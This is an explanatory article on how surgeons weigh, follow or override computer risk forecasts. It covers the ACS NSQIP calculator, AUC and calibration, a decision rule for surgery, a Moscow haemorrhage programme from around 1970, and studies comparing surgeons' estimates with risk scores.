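# How surgeons weigh, follow or override computer forecasts of surgical outcome

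## What a surgical outcome forecast says and what it leaves to the surgeon

A surgical outcome forecast is a computed probability or yes-or-no prediction of what will happen to one patient under a stated treatment. Computer programs have produced such forecasts since around 1970, and a Moscow programme for patients with brain haemorrhage was among the early ones. Many forecasts now come from risk calculators, which turn a patient's details into probabilities of death or complications after an operation. The decision to operate has remained with the surgeon and the patient, who has to consent. How much of that decision even a very good forecast could settle depends on what it measures.

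### From a patient's details to a percentage

One example is the American College of Surgeons' public online calculator. It uses data from a registry, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), whose member hospitals record patients' condition before surgery and their complications for 30 days afterwards. The surgeon enters the code of the planned procedure and 20 facts about the patient, such as age, body mass index, diabetes and whether the case is an emergency. According to the College's *About the ACS Risk Calculator*, the calculator then gives estimates for 19 outcomes within 30 days, including death, pneumonia, a return to the operating room and discharge to a nursing home.

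The percentages come from a model fitted to past cases. Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, built the first universal version from 1,414,006 operations at 393 hospitals. They used logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a weight. The weights add up to a score, s, and the probability of the outcome is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of −4.6 means a risk of about 1%. If heart failure, say, added 0.7 to the score, the risk would be about 2%. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the computed risks best match what happened to the patients in the registry. The operation also has a weight, which the team estimated beforehand for each of 2,805 procedure codes.

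The College has since replaced regression with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier trees left. *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version trained on 80% of 5,020,713 operations and checked on cases from the other 20%. The trees can pick up combinations that nobody specified, so smoking may affect the forecast more for one operation than for another. A forecast of 4% still means, roughly, that four in 100 past patients with similar entries had the outcome.

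A surgeon who does not know an answer can leave that field of the risk calculator at its default, which is usually "No", according to the American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions*. The calculator then treats a condition nobody has checked for as absent.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a forecast ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. For forecasts of death, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen survivor. Suppose six patients have an operation. The two who die had forecasts of 30% and 10%, and the four who live had 20%, 5%, 5% and 2%. Pairing each death with each survivor gives eight pairs, and the forecasts rank seven correctly, so the AUC is 7/8, or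 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. The systematic review *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) counts 0.7 as acceptable, 0.8 as excellent and 0.9 as outstanding.

Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. If 100 patients each have a forecast of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

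A model can rank patients correctly by risk without estimating the size of the risk correctly, and vice versa. If 20 of 100 patients die, a model that gave 4% to each patient who died and 1% to each who lived has a perfect AUC of 1.0, yet its forecasts add up to only 1.6 deaths. A model that gave every patient 20% predicted the total exactly, but its AUC is 0.5 because it didn't rank them. The first model is far more useful for deciding whom to watch most closely after surgery, but the second is less misleading for telling a patient how dangerous the operation is. Researchers often add the Brier score, which reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.18 here and the second 0.16.

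Real forecasts go wrong in both ways. *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Ergin, Ergin and colleagues, 2026) tested the calculator's current version on the records of 198 patients who had emergency surgery for bowel cancer at an Istanbul hospital, by comparing its forecasts with the patients' actual outcomes.

| Outcome within 30 days | AUC | Patients expected to have it | Patients who had it |
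|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.882 | 24.3 | 25 |
| Pneumonia | 0.768 | 14.4 | 50 |
| Cardiac complication | 0.799 | 7.7 | 28 |
| Ileus (the bowel stops moving) | 0.584 | 72.3 | 67 |
| Surgical site infection | 0.544 | 25.4 | 80 |

The calculator ranked patients well by their risk of death and predicted the total number of deaths accurately, although with only 25 deaths the match in totals could be partly luck. For pneumonia and cardiac complications, it ranked patients respectably but put the risk about 3.5 times too low. For ileus, it predicted the total nearly correctly but hardly distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. For surgical site infection, it neither ranked patients well nor predicted the total accurately.

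Some of the gap between forecast and recorded complications may come from the hospital's records, since Ergin and colleagues took complications from routine diagnoses and did not check them against NSQIP's criteria. Cohen and colleagues, who work for the College, argue more broadly that many unfavourable outside tests are small and cover few hospitals. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is less help to a patient in the hospital Ergin and colleagues studied, where the average forecast risk of pneumonia was 7% and the recorded rate was 25%.

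The AUC also overstates how useful a model is to a surgeon when the model covers many kinds of surgery. In the 2013 data of Bilimoria and colleagues, the AUC for a composite of complications was 0.816 across all operations and 0.715 among colon operations alone. Ranking major bowel surgery as riskier than minor procedures raises the overall figure, but surgeons can do that without a computer. The lower figure is more relevant to a decision about one patient and one operation.

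### The decision rule

Three outputs are easily confused: the risk if the patient has the operation, the risk if the patient does not, and a recommendation. Most calculators, including the American College of Surgeons', give only the risk with the operation, mostly because the models learn from registries of people who had surgery. These registries have no data on how patients fared without it. In heart surgery, too, hospitals do not routinely collect data on patients turned down for an operation, according to *A machine learning algorithm-based risk prediction score for in-hospital/30-day mortality*. Some of the missing data is becoming available. The College's *ACS Releases First-Ever Risk-Adjusted Report for Improving Emergency General Surgery* (2026) announced figures on more than 32,000 emergency cases from 86 hospitals, including patients whom surgeons treated without operating. But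 the report compares hospitals and does not forecast outcomes for individual patients.

Given both probabilities, the rule for deciding is short:

Operate if (chance of a good outcome with surgery) − (chance of a good outcome without surgery) > burden of surgery.

The burden has to be in the same units as the chances, percentage points of a good outcome. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) gives the general form for any treatment and sets the burden at the smallest gain for which the patient would accept the treatment. A patient who would be undecided at a gain of 5 points is treating the bad outcome as about 20 times worse than going through the treatment, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20.

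Suppose a good outcome means living independently six months later. The forecast chance of this is 62% with surgery and 50% without, and the burden is 5 points. The gain of 12 points exceeds the burden, so the rule favours operating. If the surgeon has reason to lower the first figure to 54%, the gain shrinks to 4 points and the rule favours not operating. In this example, the chance with surgery must be above 55% for the rule to favour operating.

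An error of eight points was enough to reverse the decision, and the AUC might not reflect it. If a model overstated every patient's chances by eight points, the ranking of patients, which determines the AUC, would stay the same. Calibration therefore matters a great deal for the choice to operate. The chance without surgery, which calculators leave out, matters as much as the figure they supply. If it had been 58% instead of 50%, the decision would also have reversed.

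Two conditions are easy to break. The burden should cover only what the definition of a good outcome leaves out, such as pain and weeks of recovery. Deaths from the operation have already lowered the 62%, so adding them to the burden would count them twice. Both probabilities must also refer to the same date. NSQIP follows patients for only 30 days, and a patient with a slow-growing cancer will almost certainly be alive in 30 days without surgery. Comparing survival over that period would make the operation look worse than no surgery, because its benefit comes years later.

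Accuracy alone does not make a forecast worth consulting. Vickers and colleagues point out that no doctor would use a model to decide on antibiotics for bacterial meningitis, because the benefit far outweighs the burden for practically everyone. They also applied their method to trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer. There, the model's usefulness depended on how large a gain patients required before accepting chemotherapy, which the model did not include. Patients who required a moderate gain did better, on average, with individual forecasts than with the trials' overall result. Those who would accept chemotherapy for a very small gain, or only for a very large one, did worse with the forecasts.

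### What the rule leaves to people

That number is for the patient to decide. With the same forecasts of 62% and 50%, a patient who dreads another stay in intensive care might want a gain of at least 15 points, and the rule would then advise against surgery because the gain is only 12. Data from past cases can't show that this preference is mistaken. What counts as a good outcome is also a matter of values, and a survival forecast doesn't cover whether the patient would want to survive in a nursing home.

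Yang and colleagues describe how a surgeon's unaided estimate, known in the literature as gestalt, can draw on an impression of the patient from the end of the bed or confidence in the theatre team. The College's calculator has no field for either. It also omits laboratory values, partly because the surgeon may not have them yet when discussing consent. The 2013 version left out the reason for the operation as well. Among the colon patients in its data, 1.3% died after surgery for diverticulitis and 25% after surgery for a failing blood supply to the bowel. Other entries, such as emergency status, made up for much of this omission.

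Surgeons can account for such facts by raising the calculator's predicted risk by one or two standard deviations if they believe the entries have missed something important. These corrections are very coarse. For an average patient having part of the colon removed, one step raised the predicted mortality in 2013 from 1.2% to 9.6%, and two steps raised it to 17.9%. Bilimoria and colleagues concede that they have no quantitative evidence that the adjusted risks are more accurate, and that the other entries may already reflect the extra illness indirectly. Surgeons also cannot lower the risk for a patient they find fitter than the entries suggest, so within the decision rule the adjustment can only count against operating.

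People also remain responsible for decisions made with a forecast. The American College of Surgeons' *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* states that the estimates do not replace a doctor's advice and that the College is not responsible for decisions made with them. Similarly, a quality measure in the American Merit-based Incentive Payment System, MIPS (2025), counts the share of non-emergency patients whose surgical team calculated their personal risks and whose surgeon discussed the results with them, regardless of what the surgeon then recommended.

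### When a decision counts as an override

An override is a decision that goes against what the forecast recommends or plainly implies. Surgeons have little occasion for one in most everyday use of calculators. In *Current use of the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program surgical risk calculator*, a survey of 99 surgeons at seven institutions, 73.7% had used the College's calculator in the past month. It gave them probabilities but no recommendation to override.

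A surgeon who operates despite a very high predicted mortality is not necessarily overriding the forecast. In the 2013 data, predicted mortality for removing part of the colon ranged from 0.1% to 95.7%. If a patient at 95.7% is certain to die without the operation, surgery still raises the chance of survival by 4.3 percentage points. A patient who considers the burden of surgery equivalent to losing 2 of those points has good reason to accept it.

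Disagreeing with a forecast differs from overriding a recommendation, and a randomised trial by Sacks and colleagues measured surgeons' risk estimates and their recommendations separately. Suppose a program forecasts a 62% chance of a good outcome with surgery and 50% without, and recommends operating because the 12-point gain exceeds the 5 points it assumes for the burden of surgery. A surgeon who believes the first figure should be 58% disagrees with the forecast but still operates, since a gain of 8 points is also more than 5. A second surgeon accepts both figures but overrides the recommendation, knowing that this patient would want a gain of 15 points. A third puts the first figure at 54% and also declines to operate, because a gain of 4 points is too small. The two refusals would look the same in the hospital's records, but only the third surgeon's depends on a claim about outcomes,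 which the results of similar patients could support or contradict.

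## The Moscow brain haemorrhage programme and its ignored forecasts

Around 1970, a Moscow team built a program that, unlike most calculators, forecast the outcome both with and without surgery for patients with bleeding inside the brain. Where the program's advice was strong, all 14 patients whose surgeons followed it lived, and all seven whose surgeons went against it died. Whether this proves that the surgeons should have followed the advice depends on why they didn't, and partly on what happened to 69 other patients.

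The figures come from a short secondary account of the programme, not from the team's own reports. Those were a five-page article in a Soviet neurology journal in 1970 and a two-page contribution to a congress in Edinburgh in 1976.

### Two forecasts for each patient

In a haemorrhagic stroke a blood vessel bursts and blood collects in the brain. Doctors can treat the patient with drugs and nursing, or a surgeon can remove the clot. The neurosurgeon Eduard Kandel, a pioneer of the operation, wanted to know which treatment worked better and asked the mathematician Israel Gelfand for help. Shelia Guberman became the project's main designer. He led an artificial intelligence team at Moscow's Institute of Applied Mathematics and had written pattern-recognition programs for geologists.

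The team tried to forecast which treatment was better for a particular patient, whereas Kandel had asked which was better in general. This approach suited Gelfand, who worked with Soviet physicians for more than 20 years. Kulikowski recalls in *Israel Moiseevitch Gelfand and the Search for an Adequate Language* that Gelfand preferred to reason from specific clinical cases rather than from group statistics.

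The result was two decision rules, both using neurological and general symptoms from the first 12 hours after the patient reached hospital. One predicted whether the patient would live or die with surgery and the other without it, giving four possible combinations of forecasts.

| Forecast with surgery | Forecast without surgery | Implied advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | Dies | Operate |
| Dies | Lives | Do not operate |
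| Lives | Lives | Surgery is not needed for survival |
| Dies | Dies | Surgery will not save the patient |

Only the top two rows give a survival-based reason to prefer one treatment. American neurologists later used similar reasoning to plan a trial. In *Early presentation of hemispheric intracerebral hemorrhage*, Lisk, Putnam and colleagues studied 75 patients to learn how to identify those who would recover completely and those who would die regardless of treatment, so that researchers could exclude both groups from the trial.

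A yes-or-no forecast oversimplifies the decision. In the top row the predicted gain from surgery is 100 percentage points, so no ordinary burden of surgery could outweigh it. The rules also covered only survival, so a patient who lived but never spoke or walked again counted as a success.

### How a computer could learn the rules

In pattern recognition, a program compares past cases with known outcomes and looks for signs that separate them. *Методы формализации профессионального знания врача в задачах медицинской диагностики* (Котов, 2002), a thesis by Yuri Kotov at the same institute, describes a version that grew out of the work of Gelfand's school. This version came decades after the haemorrhage rules and may differ from them in detail, but it illustrates how such a rule can work.

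Each symptom has one of three values: yes, no or unknown. The program compares patients who died with patients who lived and keeps the symptoms that differ between the two groups. It can choose them with a chi-squared test, which measures whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The typical answers in one group then form a template. A new patient gets one vote for each answer that matches the template, and the program assigns the patient to that group if the votes pass a threshold.

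Suppose the template for death without surgery consists of deep coma, one enlarged pupil, disturbed breathing and age over 60 (signs invented for illustration), and three votes are enough to forecast death. A 70-year-old in a deep coma with one enlarged pupil and normal breathing gets three votes, so the forecast is death. If nobody recorded the pupils, the same patient gets two votes and the forecast changes to survival.

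A doctor can check a rule like this by hand because it uses few signs. In a study of how women with a scarred uterus should give birth, Котов narrowed more than 450 variables to fewer than 10. A search through so many candidates can turn up coincidences. If 450 signs were no better than coin tosses and the team had only three patients who died and three who lived, each sign would have a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, and about 14 would do so. Larger groups make this less likely, but a rule that fits old cases still needs to be tested on new ones.

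The Moscow team also lacked the most useful measurement, the size of the bleed. Rules designed around 1970 could account for it only through its effects on the patient, because computed tomography (CT), which shows the bleeding directly, arrived in 1973, according to MedLink's *Hypertensive intracerebral hemorrhage*. Before CT, doctors often had to infer from symptoms whether a stroke was a haemorrhage at all. Зограбян, Дадиванян and colleagues (1973), in *Применение математического метода теорий игр в дифференциальной диагностике мозговых инсультов*, used a Soviet Minsk-22 computer to weight the symptoms that distinguish two kinds of haemorrhage from a blocked artery. Once CT was available, Walshe (1977), in *The Diagnosis of Hypertensive Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, reviewed 68 cases and found that the size of a bleed in either of two deep regions of the brain allowed an accurate prognosis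 at the onset.

### The two-year test

Before surgeons received any forecasts, the team tested the rules for two years. Staff sent each patient's data to the computer and put both forecasts in the patient's file. A month later the team compared the forecasts with the outcomes, and 90% were correct. The test used new patients, which is much better than reusing the cases from which the rules were built. It was a silent test only if the treating doctors did not read the forecasts in the file.

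The 90% figure is hard to judge without the death rate, which is missing from the account. If 80% of the patients had died, a rule that predicted death for everyone would have been 80% correct.

A more serious problem is that the team could check only one of the two forecasts for each patient, who either had surgery or did not. Nobody could find out whether a patient who died without surgery would have lived with it. The advice to operate depends on both forecasts, and it can be worthless even when the rule behind each one is 90% accurate.

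If surgery made no difference to any of 90 patients, and each rule was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the other rule, the two forecasts would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong. That would happen for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of patients, so about 16 of the 90 would appear to need one treatment rather than the other. The real programme gave strong advice to 21 of 90. Both rules used the same early symptoms, so their errors probably overlapped and false advice would have been rarer than in this example. Still, the accuracy figure alone is weak support for the advice, and the outcomes of the patients who received it are more informative.

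### Ninety patients in five years

After the test, the computer's forecasts went straight to the surgeon on duty, who made the final decision. Over five years, surgeons received forecasts for 90 patients, about 18 a year.

| Program's strong advice | What the surgeon did | Patients | Lived | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | Operated | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Operate | Did not operate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
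| Do not operate | Did not operate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Do not operate | Operated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No strong advice | Not given | 69 | Not given | Not given |

Chance is a poor explanation for the top two rows. The program strongly advised surgery for 16 patients, and the five who died were exactly the five who did not have it. If surgery made no difference to who died, any five of the 16 were equally likely to be the ones who died. There are 4,368 ways to choose five people from 16, so the probability of this result is 1 in 4,368. For the five patients with advice against surgery, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 in 10, which is unremarkable, because there are ten ways to choose two people from five.

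Small numbers also leave the size of the effect uncertain. Given no deaths among 11 patients with surgery and five deaths out of five without it, the true death rates in such cases could plausibly be as high as 24% with surgery and as low as 55% without it (one-sided 95% limits). Even at those limits, a gap of about 30 points would remain. For the patients with advice against surgery, the corresponding limits overlap, so those five cases are compatible with surgery having no effect.

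The record also suggests that the strong advice was not pure noise. In the imaginary programme where surgery made no difference, one of the two forecasts had to be wrong whenever they disagreed. If surgeons had chosen treatments without considering who was likely to live, the forecast for the treatment each patient received would have been wrong about half the time, but in Moscow it was right for all 21 patients.

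### Why five patients went without surgery

The calculation of 1 in 4,368 treats the surgeons' decisions as random. The reasons the five patients went without surgery matter more than the calculation, but the account describes them only as "different reasons".

If patients went without surgery because the operating theatre was busy or their families objected on principle, the reason had little to do with their chances. The comparison would then resemble a small experiment and give good evidence that surgery saved lives. It would not give that evidence if surgeons refused to operate because the patients were already dying.

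A patient could realistically deteriorate after the forecast. Pavel Svyatochevsky's Russian neurosurgical thesis, *Применение интеллектуальных систем поддержки принятия решений в малоинвазивной хирургии гипертензивных внутричерепных гематом* (Святочевский, 2025), reports that a haemorrhage can expand during the first 24 hours and that even small growth can greatly raise the risk of death. It also cites a Canadian study in which prognostic scores predicted deaths better when doctors calculated them from a scan at 24 hours than from the patient's condition on arrival. The Moscow rules used symptoms from the first 12 hours, so a surgeon who saw the patient later could have known about a collapse that the program had no data on.

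Timing could produce the same pattern without any judgement by the surgeon. A patient who died while staff were preparing for the operation would count as one who did not have it, whereas everyone who had surgery had survived long enough to reach the theatre.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose five of the 16 patients had worsened and had a 90% risk of death with or without surgery, while the other 11 were stable and had a 5% risk either way. If surgeons operated only on the stable patients, the probability of the exact Moscow result, with 11 survivors after surgery and five deaths without it, would be 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹¹, or about 1 in 3, even though surgery had no effect. The difference in survival would be due entirely to confounding by indication, the distortion that arises when treated and untreated patients differ beforehand.

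On that reading, the surgeons correctly distinguished the patients who would live from those who would die, and the program's advice to operate on those who would die was mistaken. The same five deaths can therefore be evidence for either the program's advice or the surgeons' decision to override it.

The two patients who had surgery against advice make the rival explanation a little harder to sustain. If surgeons avoided operating on dying patients, one would expect the patients they did operate on to do well, but these two died. Anyone defending the explanation must also assume that surgeons sometimes operated on a failing patient as a last resort. That's plausible, since a sudden decline might lead a surgeon to give up on one patient and try surgery on another. But a believer in the program needs to assume only that the forecasts were right.

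### Who was counted

The people who built the system also seem to have reported its results. This is unlikely to have biased the recorded outcomes much, because it is hard to be wrong about whether a patient has died. Deciding which advice counted as strong left more room for judgement. If the team decided this after seeing the outcomes, it could have unintentionally placed a failed forecast among the 69 cases with no strong advice.

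The perfect score is only weak evidence of this. If each forecast had a 90% chance of being right, as in the earlier test, the chance of 21 correct forecasts in a row would be about 11%. The clearest cases might also be easier to predict, which would raise that figure.

Leaving out a single case would not have created the pattern. If the account omitted a twelfth patient who had surgery as advised and died, one of the 12 patients who had surgery would have died, as would all five who did not have it. The probability of a split at least that extreme by chance would be about 1 in 1,000. To explain the record, selective reporting would have to involve several patients, or combine with differences in how ill the patients were.

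Results for the other 69 would help with both problems. They would show whether the forecasts stayed about 90% accurate once surgeons were using them, how often surgeons operated when the program gave no strong advice, and how those patients fared. If nearly all the patients surgeons declined to operate on died, including those for whom the program gave no strong advice, the surgeons were probably choosing whom to operate on by prognosis. It would also help to know whether the 90 were all the haemorrhage patients the clinic admitted or a selection of them.

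### What trials of surgery found

In randomised trials, chance decides who is assigned to surgery, so the surgeon's choice of patients cannot explain a difference in outcome. Several trials have tested surgery for brain haemorrhage since the Moscow programme. STICH compared early surgery with initial medical treatment, and STICH II did the same for clots near the surface of the brain. In MISTIE III, surgeons used a clot-dissolving drug to help drain the clot through a thin tube. ENRICH tested early removal through a narrow port. The table gives deaths because death was the outcome the Moscow rules predicted.

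| Trial | Patients | Deaths counted after | Deaths with surgery | Deaths with medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STICH (2005) | 1,033 | 6 months | 36% | 37% |
| STICH II (2013) | 601 | 6 months | 18% | 24% |
| MISTIE III (2019) | 506 | 30 days | 9% | 15% |
| ENRICH (2024) | 300 | 30 days | 9% | 18% |

The differences range from 1 to 9 percentage points. STICH, STICH II and MISTIE III did not show that surgery improved patients' recovery overall. ENRICH found better recovery at six months, but the benefit came from patients with bleeds near the surface rather than deep ones. For bleeding in the basal ganglia, a deep region, Cleveland Clinic's *Novel imaging model of basal ganglia ICH predicts outcomes* says it is unknown whether any method of removing the clot is better than the best medical care.

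These small differences can't fairly be held against the Moscow program, because the trsial results are averages over everyone enrolled, while the program picked out the patients it predicted surgery would save. Among patients for whom it strongly advised surgery, the death rate was 0% with surgery and 100% without it.

A fairer comparison is to take the program's advice literally and work out the average effect it implies. Surgery would save 16 of the 90 patients and kill five. If it made no difference to the other 69, operating on all 90 would mean 11 fewer deaths than operating on none, a reduction of 12 percentage points. This is more than any of the four trials found, though not much more than ENRICH found. It is hard to reconcile with STICH, which was large enough that it would probably have detected a true difference of 12 points. Kandel's patients, operations and medical care were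 different from those in the trials, so the trials can't settle whether the advice was right in Moscow in the 1970s. But they do make it doubtful that surgery was saving so large a share of haemorrhage patients in general.

The trials also don't rule out the programme's premise that surgery helps some patients a lot and harms others. Святочевский criticises earlier comparisons of surgery and medical treatment for mixing very different cases, with clots from 10 to more than 130 millilitres and patients from fully awake to deeply comatose. In such a mix, the average effect could be near zero even if surgery helped some patients and harmed others.

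Later attempts to find the patients who benefit have not agreed on where to look. When STICH II came out, its leader, David Mendelow, offered surgeons a formula, which Medical Xpress' *Brain haemorrhage patients offered better treatment* (2013) reports as:

10 × Glasgow Coma Score − age in years − 0.64 × clot volume in millilitres.

The Glasgow Coma Score measures consciousness from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully awake), so a low total means a poor prognosis. The formula favours surgery when the total is below 27.672. A 65-year-old with a coma score of 12 and a 40-millilitre clot gets 120 − 65 − 25.6 = 29.4, which favours medical treatment. A coma score of 11 would lower the total to 19.4, which favours surgery. Mendelow called the work "a definitive guide", which is too strong for a cut-off that came with a trial showing no clear benefit overall.

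Святочевский's system forecasts the result of surgery, with an accuracy of 93% for death and 87% for recovery. It favours surgery for patients with a good prognosis and not for those with a poor one, many of whom Mendelow's formula would send to the operating theatre. The Moscow rules compared the forecast outcome with surgery to the forecast outcome without it, but neither of these tools does. A single forecast can't show whether a poor prognosis means that the patient needs an operation or that an operation would be useless.

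The newer system's results are also a reason for caution about the 11 survivors in Moscow. Святочевский reports that deaths after surgery fell from 53% to 14.9%. The thesis is inconsistent about deaths among all patients, with or without surgery. Святочевский reports a fall from 32% to 26% in the introduction, but writes in the conclusion that the system did not affect total mortality.

The death rate after surgery can fall steeply even if no more patients survive. If surgeons operate on 40 of 100 patients and 20 of them die, the death rate after surgery is 50%. If 12 of the other 60 patients also die, there are 32 deaths in total. If the surgeons then use a forecast to avoid operating on 18 patients who would die either way, they perform 22 operations and lose two patients. The death rate after surgery drops to 9%, but 32 patients still die. Similarly, the survival of all 11 Moscow patients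 who had the recommended operation could mean that surgery saved every one of them, or that the surgeons chose 11 people who would have lived anyway.

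## How accurate surgeons' own forecasts are beside the machine's

An override helps a patient only when the surgeon knows something the program missed. The Moscow record can't show whether the surgeons who overrode the program had such knowledge. Later researchers looked for it by asking surgeons to write down a forecast before anyone knew the outcome, then comparing it with a risk score's forecast. Yang and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided estimates, covering 33,657 patients, and 28 of the studies included a score for comparison.

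### Deaths, complications and benefits

Surgeons are fairly good at ranking patients by their risk of dying soon after an operation, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.90 across eight studies in the review. In every study that compared surgeons with risk scores, at least one score ranked patients better, but the average improvement in AUC was only 0.05. Even that slightly overstates the scores' advantage. One team tested its score on the same patients it had used to build it. Another tried every published score it could find for leg amputation, so the best of them may have done better partly by luck.

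Surgeons are worse at judging the size of the risk. In five of the six studies with usable figures, the risk of death they forecast averaged 1.5 to 2.2 times the actual death rate. In the sixth, 12 surgeons underestimated the risk in 30 written case descriptions. In the amputation study, about 10% of patients died within 30 days, while the consultants' forecasts averaged about 18%. Overestimating the risk doesn't necessarily lead a surgeon to decide against operating, if the surgeon is equally pessimistic about the patient's chances without surgery.

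Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons have a longer period in mind than the 30 days on which researchers score them. A study of 5,099 heart patients fits this idea. Surgeons forecast the risk of death with no time limit, and their forecasts averaged 5.6%, between the 3.3% of patients who died within 30 days and the 7% who died within a year. But confusion about the period can't be the whole explanation, because the amputation surgeons gave separate forecasts for 30 days and for one year, and the consultants overestimated both, by 81% and 24%.

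For complications in general, surgeons' AUCs were lower, from 0.64 to 0.78, and their errors had no consistent direction.

*Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) covered 27 earlier studies and 20,898 patients. The 2019 and 2025 reviews agree on deaths but seem to disagree on complications. Surgeons beat the scores in three of five comparisons in the 2019 review, while the scores ranked patients better in five of seven in the 2025 review. Much of this change comes from how the reviewers counted. One study of 859 patients counted in favour of the surgeons in the first review and in favour of the scores in the second, because the surgeons' AUC (0.78) was higher than that of POSSUM, a long-established risk score (0.76), but lower than that of its revised version, P-POSSUM (0.84).

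The reviews also differ on experience: three of four studies in the 2019 review leaned towards trainees as the better forecasters, while three of four in the 2025 review favoured consultants. Feedback may matter more than seniority. In the study of 859 patients, surgeons forecast complications for one group, learned the outcomes, and then forecast for a second group. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90, while POSSUM's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the second group was probably not much easier to predict.

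Dilaver and colleagues found that surgeons were weakest at predicting long-term results, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.75. Surgeons tended to expect more pain relief and better function after spinal, orthopaedic and brain operations than patients got. This optimism favours surgery in the decision rule, but surgeons also overestimate deaths, which counts against it, so the net effect will depend on the operation.

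Carpal tunnel release, which frees a trapped nerve at the wrist, carries little risk, so almost the only question is how much it will help the patient. In *Algorithm Versus Expert*, Loos, Hoogendam and colleagues (2024) asked 13 surgeons at a Dutch chain of hand clinics to estimate each patient's probability of improving by at least 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 symptom scale six months after surgery. A machine-learning model made the same forecast from five scores in questionnaires the patients had filled in beforehand.

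| 97 patients | Surgeons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Correct yes-or-no forecasts | 65% | 78% |
| Calibration | Poor below 30% and above 80% | No clear deviation |

When surgeons put the chance of improvement above 80%, fewer patients improved than the surgeons expected. The study was small because the team had to stop before reaching the planned 146 patients, and the difference in AUC was borderline statistically significant.

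On average, the surgeons correctly predicted patients' symptom scores after six months, but they thought the symptoms before surgery were worse than the patients reported, so they expected too much improvement. The model had the starting score as one of its five inputs. That is a big advantage, because the scale stops at 1 and a patient who starts at 1.6 can't improve by 0.8 points. The surgeons might close some of the gap with the model if they saw the patients' questionnaire answers.

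### What the surgeon's estimate adds to the model's

Two forecasters with the same AUC can be wrong about different patients, so comparing their average accuracy doesn't show whether overrides help. A more useful test puts both forecasts into one model. If patients with the same computed risk die more often when the surgeon was more worried about them, the surgeon has information that is missing from the computer's forecast.

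Two studies that compared surgeons' forecasts with a model's seem to contradict each other. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) describes the first, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers texted surgeons just before an operation to ask whether the patient's risk of complications or death was lower than average, average or higher than average, and collected answers for 216 patients. They also built a model from the data behind the College's calculator, using 9,182 general surgery patients at the same hospital. The surgeons' answers had an AUC of 0.70 for any complication, the clinical data 0.83, and the two together also 0.83.

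The second study, SNAP-2, was far larger. It covered adults who had inpatient surgery during one week of 2017 at 274 hospitals in Britain, Australia and New Zealand (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020, *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*). Before each operation, the team caring for the patient chose one of six bands for the risk of death within 30 days, from below 1% to above 50%. The researchers compared these estimates with three published scores, of which the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) did best. Among 17,845 patients whose teams had used no such score, the AUC was 0.89 for the teams and 0.90 for SORT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.92, better than either alone. Most of the improvement over the teams' estimates came from correctly lowering the predicted risk for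 patients who survived.

The combined model is a logistic regression, so anyone can work out how much weight it gives to each side:

s = −6.403 + 0.0403 × (SORT risk in %) + (points for the team's band)

The risk of death is again 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The team's band scores 0 points if it is below 1%, 3.074 if it is 5.1–10% and 4.156 if it is 10.1–50%. For a patient with a SORT risk of 5%, the combined forecast is 0.2% if the team chose the lowest band, 4.2% if it chose 5.1–10%, and about 11% if it chose 10.1–50%. If the team's band stays at 5.1–10%, raising the SORT risk from 1% to 20% only moves the combined forecast from 3.6% to 7.4%. The clinicians' opinion affects the combined forecast more than the SORT risk does, which would not happen if they were merely repeating what SORT already contained.

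This is the best evidence that clinicians know something a score misses, but the estimates came from whole teams, including anaesthetists, so they do not measure surgeons' judgement alone. Teams may also have acted on their own worries, for instance by booking an intensive care bed, and so prevented some of the deaths they expected, which would make their estimates look more pessimistic than they were.

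### Why Boston and SNAP-2 may differ

The Boston question allowed only three answers, and 40% of patients got "higher than average". About 24% of patients had a complication. Even if the "higher" group had included all of them, it would also have included many patients without complications. Two patients with the same answer count as only half a correct ranking in the AUC, so it could not have exceeded 0.89. By contrast, the bands in SNAP-2 let a team separate a 2% risk from a 20% one.

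SORT also leaves more information for clinicians to add. Wong and colleagues count eight inputs for their combined model, including the clinicians' estimate, compared with 21 for the College's calculator. A surgeon's concern about a patient's heart failure adds information only if the score doesn't already include heart problems. The studies also predicted different outcomes, and surgeons are worse at ranking patients by risk of complications than by risk of death.

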